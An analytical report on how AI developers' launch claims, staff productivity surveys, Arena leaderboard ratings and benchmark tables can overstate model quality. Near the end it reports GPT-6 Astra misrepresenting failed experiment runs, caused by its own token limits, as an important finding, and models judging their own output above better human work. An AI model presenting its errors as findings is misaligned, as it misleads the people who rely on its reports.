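Both of the later intervals include zero. A more serious reason for METR to distrust these figures is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because of it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

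If developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the time for four tasks out of five by 10% and the time for the fifth by 60%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 20% overall. If developers keep the tasks with the 60% saving out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

METR also doubts its time measurements for developers who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while they waited. It concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and more than these results suggest, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued it, but not how much time it saved them, since the developers in the first trial also believed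 that AI was helping them.

A newer design avoids the problem because nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

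This pilot had a single task, so it can't show how much Fable 5 helps with other work. But it does measure the difference between a new model and an older one, which a launch claim needs to establish. Customers would learn more from a few results like this than from another estimate of how long a job would have taken by hand.

### What developers' own staff report

AI companies also survey their own employees, who use new models early and for demanding work. Anthropic reported one such survey in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. According to The Decoder, the company surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that the model had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic recommended great caution in interpreting the survey result.

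Reports of higher "productivity" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic didn't define the term. A fourfold increase could mean that AI helps the company as much as getting four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour they work now. Redwood Research says an effect that large would make it expect powerful AI much sooner. But employees might instead have meant that they finished certain tasks four times as fast, which is a much weaker claim.

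METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings in a survey of 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. This may be because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who builds an interactive data dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but the dashboard may not be worth a day's work.

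Anthropic studied how its engineers and researchers used its coding tool and found that 8.6% of the tasks were small fixes that people said they would normally put off. Together, these fixes may well be useful, but the time they would have taken by hand is a poor measure of their value.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people in METR's survey reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

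Estimates based on records of actual work can also overstate productivity gains. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Anthropic's coding tool, but treated this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

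*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Both this estimate and the employees' could be right, because the employees were judging their own output, while a company's progress also depends on its computing power and on how quickly experiments finish. But METR's estimate suggests that a company whose staff feel four times as productive may be progressing much less than four times as fast.

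Readers can't fully check that assessment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors.

### When a modest answer suits the developer

Customer quotations are likely to make a model look too good, but a staff survey can make it look too weak. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low.

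METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The key question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%.

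Employees could also get a hint of the expected result from the wording. Anthropic put the question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. At the top, it told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on the higher answers could correct only answers that were too high, so any misunderstandings among the other 11 employees would have gone unnoticed.

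Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", because one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

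METR recommended asking more people, using neutral wording and including an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to state how long each person had used the model and with what kind of access. For productivity surveys, METR suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers as well as the people doing the work.

### Making tester reports stronger

Testers could choose some of their tasks before they see the new model. These should include work that the old model did well, because otherwise the test can't reveal a decline. It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks against the standard it expects of employees, and that none of the models met it. Testers can then explore freely. Anyone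 who reports a time saving should log the hours spent writing instructions, checking the output and fixing mistakes.

If a handful of customers report no problems, that is weak evidence that a model is free of a fault that affects only some users. If a fault affects one user in 20, a group of 20 testers has about a 64% chance of including someone who runs into it, and a group of 60 has about a 95% chance.

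A developer could also classify every comment it receives instead of quoting the most vivid ones. Two people would separately label each comment by topic and whether the tester found the new model better, worse or about the same, then report the totals and how often their labels agreed. The totals should include the testers who never replied. If 25 of 40 testers reply and 20 of them prefer the new model, 80% of those who replied prefer it, but the share among all 40 could be anywhere from 50% to 88%.

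Publishing the negative reports would help customers most. Some testers won't want their names next to a complaint, but the developer could describe the task without naming the company. Every's review of Fable 5.1 lists jobs for which readers should keep Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol available, such as briefs with strict word limits and work in which every quotation has to be right. A launch announcement could include a similar list. Anthropic already does some of this. Mowshowitz reports that it recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks, even though Fable 5.2 is newer and more powerful.

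## How developers choose which comparisons to publish

Developers can report preference rates and leaderboard ratings selectively, just as they can publish testers' praise and withhold their complaints. Even if every comparison behind a launch claim is fair, the claim can exaggerate the model's quality if the developer ran many comparisons and published only the most favorable.

### The best of several scores

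Suppose a developer collects votes on ten equally good variants of a model. Their ratings will differ anyway, because each contains some random error. If the developer publishes only the highest, it will usually publish a lucky one. When the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the average result is

published rating = true rating + c × standard error

where *c* depends only on the number of variants:

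| Variants tested | c | Average gain if the standard error is 10 rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. The standard error is roughly 347/√n for a model with *n* decisive votes against closely matched models, so 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes.

A 20-point lead on Arena predicts a win rate of only 52.9%, which few users would notice. It can still move a model up many places in the ranking, because Moondra and colleagues found only 50 points between first place and fiftieth.

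Real variants also differ in quality, and picking the best one is a normal part of developing a model. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the standard error. The top variant's measured rating will be about 22 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will be real. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the lead grows to about 34 points, and four-fifths of it is real. Choosing a variant this way is legitimate as long as the developer releases the one it tested, although the published rating will still be somewhat too high.

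### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena, the voting site first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, tests many models before their release. Visitors compare two answers, and sometimes one comes from an unreleased model with a codename. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the procedure. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first. It then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model from the site. A developer can test several variants this way.

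Arena explains that AI companies already test many variants internally, and that testing them on the site gives the public some influence over which ones go further. This is a reasonable argument for private tests, but it would hold even if the scores were published afterwards.

The site started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders turned it into a company in April 2025. LMArena wrote at the time that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. That September, it began selling evaluations based on its visitors' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue from this service rose from $30 million in December to $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly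 if they used less.

Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers of LMArena in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion by October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Those companies can't easily buy votes, because visitors don't know which model they are judging. But a paying developer learns more about what visitors like, and can use that to train a model that wins more votes.

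### Llama 4 in April 2025

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, appeared in second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it. Meta had submitted a different version to the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the site, where it entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

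Visitors may well have preferred the experimental version, and its rating may have been accurate, but the rating was for a model that people could not download. More votes would not have solved this problem. Meta had included "Experimental" in the name, but readers couldn't tell from that word alone how differently the two versions would perform.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Later that month, researchers from Cohere and several universities and research institutes published a much broader criticism of the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers disclose that some of them had submitted Cohere's models to the leaderboard.

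To find private variants, the team collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity. It traced 27 variants to Meta, all from the month before Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. Another 16 variants on the leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. The team found none from academic laboratories. The count shows that Meta had many chances to pick a high score, but the team could not see the variants' scores, so it could not tell how much Meta gained.

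They then tested the effect of multiple submissions using Cohere's own models. First they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Next they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real.

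Developers also differed in how much they could learn from the site. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. On their busiest days, some OpenAI and Google models appeared in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every request the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

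One month's requests help developers prepare for the next month's. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much this data could help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

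| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly. The extra wins may still reflect a real improvement, since learning to answer users' questions well is useful even if it adds no knowledge. But a reader who took the win rate as a measure of general ability would have badly misjudged the change.

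The team also objects that Arena stopped showing many models without announcing it. They count 205 such models, while the official list of retired models has 47. In a simulation with four models, the type of request changed halfway through, and retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking. The retired model's old results still affected the other models' ratings, even though those results came from a different mix of requests. Open models were somewhat more likely to be retired. Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

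### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the criticisms. The table covers the points about access and training data.

| Criticism | LMArena's answer | How well the answer holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Open models receive little of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, and the 8.8% in the paper left out models such as Llama | The numbers nearly agree. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together |
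| Large developers get special access to private tests | Any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 | Permission helps only developers that know about it. Cohere's team says it learned of the practice in talks with Arena that began in November 2024 |
| The policy on private tests was unstated | Arena had published its policy in March 2024 | LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers can test several variants, so the old policy was probably unclear on this point |
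| Large developers' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer it | This is a fair reason, but those developers still receive more data |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | Correct. The result shows a gain on requests like Arena's, not a higher Arena rating |

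The two sides disagree most about how much a developer can gain by testing many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected top score. LMArena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than random error would produce after a thousand votes.

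LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because the formula gives 14. This estimate covers only the gain from luck. The simulated variants also differed in quality, so the larger gains in the simulations include the benefit of finding a better model, which LMArena considers a good thing.

They also interpret the duplicate entries differently. LMArena points out that the margins of error of the two ratings overlap, so the gap is not evidence that Arena treats identical models differently. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings gains from the noise even when the measurement is working properly. In this case the average gain would be about six points.

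LMArena's best argument is that votes keep arriving after a model's release. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and releases the highest-rated one. Its rating will start about 22 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original ones, the expected error drops to about seven points, and after 9,000 new votes it is about two. However, launch announcements appear on the first day, when the error is largest.

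Arena had first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score. This answer disappointed Willison because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. He also thought hiding the other scores deprived the public of useful information about how well a company builds models. New votes correct the winner's rating, but the public still can't see from them that 26 other variants scored lower.

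### What Arena changed

On 27 May, LMArena (2025) published a policy that addressed some of these complaints. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that others could recalculate the ratings.

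Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that by April 2026 the warning applied to any model that had been tested anonymously, however few variants the developer had tried. But the new policy requires only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number, and it mentions releasing "a fraction of the data" instead of every vote used in the ranking.

Arena also introduced a rule that would cover a case like Llama 4. Developers who want a score for a model that is available only on Arena when it launches must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release to the public within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

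The most recent policy still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. It sets no fixed limit on how many they test and doesn't require anyone to publish the number.

### Selection inside a launch post

A developer can choose the voters, their questions and the competing models for a comparison in its own launch post, whereas it doesn't choose any of these on Arena.

A developer that compares a new model with an equally good one on ten types of request, using three groups of raters for each, gets 30 preference rates. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant win for the new model, so if the results are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one will. The developer could then truthfully announce, for example, that lawyers preferred the new model's contract summaries, without disclosing the other 29 results.

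Real differences between raters give developers even more comparisons to choose from. For example, a rival could probably have beaten Grok 4 by choosing raters who wrote in Arabic, even though Grok 4 ranked high overall on Arena.

The GPT-6 Astra launch page shows several other choices, mostly with benchmarks. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If a model performs equally well at five effort levels and has an independent random error at each, the best of the five scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. On a test of 100 questions with a true score of 50%, that is nearly six percentage points. The real effect may be smaller, because the errors probably aren't independent when the questions stay the same. Customers also may not get all the published scores at any single effort level.

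OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company tests capabilities at maximum effort to find their upper limit, and safety at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for most use. This makes sense for judging risk, but customers who read both sets of results should not assume they describe the model at the same setting.

The software around a model can matter even more than effort. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran Astra with its own software and two changed settings, which it says better match real-world performance and don't specifically target the test. It doesn't say whether Opus 5 had equivalent settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that NVIDIA raised Opus 5's score from roughly 30% to 100% by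 adding memory and other tools. The gap in OpenAI's table may therefore be a poor guide to what each model could do with the best available software.

A limit that affects only the older model can also exaggerate progress. On a test of recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, so Astra's score was about seven times as high. OpenAI says in a footnote that a cap on the number of turns held the older model back, and that it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but people who read only the table will see the larger ratio.

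OpenAI also published results where Astra trailed other models. Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, below Fable 5.1's 65.7 and Opus 5's 63.1, and it was nearly eight points behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. OpenAI also explains some of the gaps in its tables. It says Fable 5 and 5.1 have no scores on three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions.

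GDPval is missing without any such explanation. OpenAI doesn't mention it in the Astra page's text, nine sets of results or footnotes, although GPT-5.5 had set a record on it as recently as April, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The section on professional work includes other tests, but none gives a win rate against human professionals.

TechRepublic found the omission odd because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was presenting Astra as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines that term partly by whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and GDPval is its own test of such work. Without a GDPval result, readers can't compare Astra with its predecessors on a measure that OpenAI had used for several launches. The omission is not evidence that Astra did badly, since the page doesn't show whether OpenAI ran the test.

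Launch figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI revised several of Astra's results after first publishing the post on 3 September. Without a dated list of changes, people who read the same page at different times can accurately quote different numbers.

### What would limit selective reporting

A developer could register each comparison before running it, recording the exact models and settings, the requests, the raters, the question they will answer and the number of judgements. An outside organisation could keep the record confidential until the launch and then publish it, so that readers could check which planned results were missing. Registration would work well against a developer that runs 30 comparisons and reports one, but less well against a developer that runs a small private trial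 and then registers only the comparison it expects to win. Unexpected results would still be worth publishing, labelled as unplanned.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then use the scores to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. For example, if 27 ratings had a standard deviation of 14 points and each had a standard error of 10, luck would account for about half of the lead. However, developers may not want competitors to see how their experiments are going, and some might move their tests in-house, where the public would learn even less. Arena could reduce that problem by publishing the scores without describing the variants.

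A developer can get an accurate score for the released model with less work by choosing a variant with one set of judgements, then collecting a new set for that variant and publishing only the new result. The new result has an average error of zero whether the developer tested two variants or 200, because the second set was not used to choose the variant. Arena's fresh votes would have the same effect if Arena excluded the earlier votes from the rating as well as from the decision to remove the "preliminary" label.

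Fixed baselines would prevent a developer from choosing a weak opponent for each launch. The developer could commit to comparing every new model with its previous best model and one leading competitor, both at stated settings. Baselines become less informative over time, as GDPval's human work was beginning to by April 2026. When a developer replaces a baseline, it should report results against both the old and the new one for at least one release so that readers can connect the two series of results.

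When an outside organization runs the comparisons, the developer no longer chooses the raters or requests, but can still choose which results to quote. Outside administration works best when the organization publishes the result whatever it is. Arena does this for public models. Once it starts testing one, it completes the test and releases the score. For unreleased models, it lets the developer withdraw and keep the result private.

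An administrator also needs funding, and the companies with the strongest interest in the results are often the ones willing to pay. Releasing every vote used in a ranking would help, because anyone could then recalculate the ratings without trusting Arena or its customers. The votes would not show which private variants a developer had abandoned, so Arena would still need to publish those variants' scores, or at least how many variants there were.

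## Whether preference agrees with independent measures of performance

Even if a developer publishes every preference comparison it ran, the comparisons don't show whether the preferred model gets more things right, finishes more work or is worth its price. Testing this requires measuring the same models in another way and comparing the results. Such checks have had mixed results, partly because the other measures often conflict with each other.

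### Predicting preference from benchmark scores

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested how well ordinary benchmark scores predict a preference ranking. They used the answers of 4,364 language models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and reasoning. To produce the preference ranking, they had reward models rather than people score each language model's answers to a separate set of 541 questions about following instructions, then ranked the language models by those scores.

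They then gave every benchmark question a weight, so that a model's score *s* became a weighted sum of its results. For every pair in which model *i* ranked above model *j*, a program adjusted the weights to reduce

log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred model wins can be calculated from weighted benchmark results instead of fitted ratings. The negative logarithm of this probability is small when the preferred model scores much higher than the other. Weights increase for questions that the preferred models tend to get right and decrease for the rest.

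The table shows how well the scores ranked models with at least 70 billion parameters. The team had not used any of these models to set the weights. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Simulated preference | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, new weights | Pairs in the right order, equal weights | Pairs in the right order, new weights |
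|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first reward model | 0.15 | 0.71 | 54% | 78% |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.04 | 0.33 | 48% | 62% |
| Honesty, first reward model | 0.20 | 0.71 | 56% | 77% |
| Honesty, second reward model | 0.19 | 0.66 | 57% | 75% |

When the benchmarks were weighted equally, they ordered the pairs little better than chance, but with new weights they ordered about three-quarters of the pairs correctly on three of the four measures. The benchmark results therefore contained a good deal of information about the simulated preferences that a plain average did not capture well.

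How far this applies to people is uncertain, because reward models imitate raters imperfectly. The two reward models for helpfulness gave very different results, and one of the two datasets behind the simulated preferences records GPT-4's preferences, not people's. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, although the team found that as few as 20 models could be enough if someone knew which to choose.

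A benchmark reweighted in this way is also no longer an independent check on preference. If raters favour confident mistakes, the new weights will favour models that make them, and the benchmark will agree with the raters because both reward the same mistakes.

Benchmarks with ordinary weights can also be poor guides to real use. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a finding that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with models' performance in clinical work. A benchmark is therefore not automatically more trustworthy than a preference rate when the two disagree.

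### Why close models are harder to rank

A benchmark can predict preferences well across hundreds of models and still be nearly useless for choosing between the best two. Suppose that preference ratings have a standard deviation of σ across all models, and a correlation of *r* with benchmark scores. If the scores predict that one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the probability that raters really do prefer it is

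Φ(d / (σ√(2(1 − r²))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. Take a standard deviation of 150 points and a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent. A predicted lead of 200 points is then right 98% of the time, but a predicted lead of 20 points is right only 59% of the time. Gaps between the leading models on Arena are often this small, so a buyer comparing them is usually in the second situation.

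The same effect may appear in Gutierrez and colleagues' results. When they included models with as few as 30 billion parameters, the correlations with equal weights were 0.33, 0.05, 0.37 and 0.32, in the order of the table above. Limiting the test to the largest models, which probably differ less in ability, roughly halved three of these correlations. The margins of error overlap, so chance could explain some of the drop.

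### Nearly equal on the rubric, far apart in the ratings

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, includes an unusually good example. Its results table includes AA-Briefcase, a test that Artificial Analysis created to imitate long office projects. A model has to search emails, Slack messages, spreadsheets and meeting transcripts, then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. The 91 tasks come from four projects, and experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months developing them.

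The table shows a rubric score and a rating for each model. The rubric score is the share of pass-or-fail requirements that the model's work met, and the rating depends partly on pairwise comparisons. The last column shows the win rate predicted from the gap between each model's rating and Opus 5.5's.

| Model | Rubric score | Rating | Predicted win rate for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 | 52% |
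| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 | 75% |
| Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 | 68% |
| Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 | 79% |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the rubric's requirements, but their ratings imply that Opus 5.5 would win about 68% of pairings between them. Gemini 4 Carbon has a slightly better rubric score than either, but its rating implies that it would lose to Opus 5.5 three times out of four. Fable 5.2 has the best rubric score by more than four points, but its rating is slightly below Opus 5.5's.

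The 68% is derived from the models' ratings, not counted from actual wins. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the rating combines comparisons of analytical quality, comparisons of presentation, and rubric scores, and that a program converts the rubric scores into imaginary matches between models. Because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are level on the rubric, the two kinds of comparison must account for nearly all of the 131-point gap. If all three parts counted equally, Opus 5.5 would lead by an average of about 197 points in the two kinds of comparison, equivalent to winning 76% of them.

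The formula behind the ratings also allows for judges who make mistakes. In the standard version of this method, called Crowd-BT, a judge of quality η picks model A with probability

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

where *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that A's work is better. With η at 0.9, a true rate of 68% would show up as 64% in the judges' verdicts. The ratings are therefore estimates of what better judges would have chosen.

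The gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 might not be. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* rates Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781, each with a margin of error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, this 15-point gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Sonnet 5.5 ranks first on the leaderboard, at 1811.

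The 13 other tests in Anthropic's table give a buyer reason to believe the rating over the rubric. Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on every one, although Mythos 5.1 stands in for Fable 5.1 on three of them. Fable 5.1 is ahead only on the rubric score, which in this case missed a real difference between the models.

Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 leads to the opposite conclusion. Opus 5.5 leads only on the AA-Briefcase rating, while Fable 5.2, or its Mythos version, beats it on the rubric and all 13 other tests. The largest practical difference is on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid digital work, where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. Mowshowitz considers this gain alone enough to show that Fable 5.2 can handle work that was previously impossible.

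The tests show that someone who chose a model by this rating alone would have missed a near doubling in completed freelance work. But Anthropic chose the tests, and many of them concern coding, science or security, so they can't show that the judges were wrong about which model writes the better board paper.

### The judges are language models

No people judge the outputs in AA-Briefcase, so its pairwise comparisons and Elo ratings are not direct evidence of what people prefer. One of three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, decides each comparison of analysis and presentation. Three slightly older models from the same companies check the rubric.

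The same three judges decide the comparisons in GDPval-AA, which uses the tasks from OpenAI's GDPval but not its professional human graders. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes "blind pairwise comparisons". The blinding consists of randomly labelling the two submissions A and B. An earlier version relied on a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

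A panel deals with favouritism better than a single judge, but only for some companies. If each judge picks its own developer's model 60% of the time when two submissions are equally good, the Claude and GPT judges' biases cancel out when an Anthropic model is compared with an OpenAI model. Against a model from Meta, Alibaba or Moonshot, which have no judge on the panel, the Anthropic model would win about 53% of comparisons between equally good submissions, which is worth 23 rating points. Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by nine points on GDPval-AA, so a bias of this size would be enough to change their order.

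Favouritism of that kind can't explain why Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1, since Anthropic made both. The judges may still share a taste for a particular layout or style of argument. Opus 5.5 also leads Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, by 1866 to 1830, with margins of error of about 26 points. Two leads are more convincing than one, but any shared taste that favours Opus 5.5 would affect both tests.

The choice of tasks affects the result even when the judges are the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ten points behind Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a predicted win rate of 49%, and 124 points behind on AA-Briefcase, a predicted win rate of 33%.

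Neither rating is therefore direct evidence that people prefer a model. Both may still be reasonable estimates of human preference, because OpenAI's automated grader agreed with GDPval's experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. But that was a different grader, assessing weaker models, and a developer that wants to claim people prefer its model would have to ask people.

The rubric is not a fully independent measure either. Its judges see the finished work and the list of requirements, but not the files that the work cites. They are told not to fail a citation merely because they can't check it, so a precise but false reference could pass. A rubric score is still better evidence of correctness than a preference, because the requirements come from experts who know what the source files contain.

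### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI grades models by hand on work its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October edition gave 11 tasks to six models.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%, which they still consider a failure. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone comparing two write-ups without looking at the experiment might have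 preferred the one with the striking result.

In November, Hong reported that the newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 82% and 65%, although they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor but not of an employee. The models did worse at research, where they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using models as judges.

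A tie on the index can thus accompany either a tie or a large gap in real work. In October, the index and the hand grading had agreed. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and the two models then did equally well on Epoch's tasks. Despite the close overall scores, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

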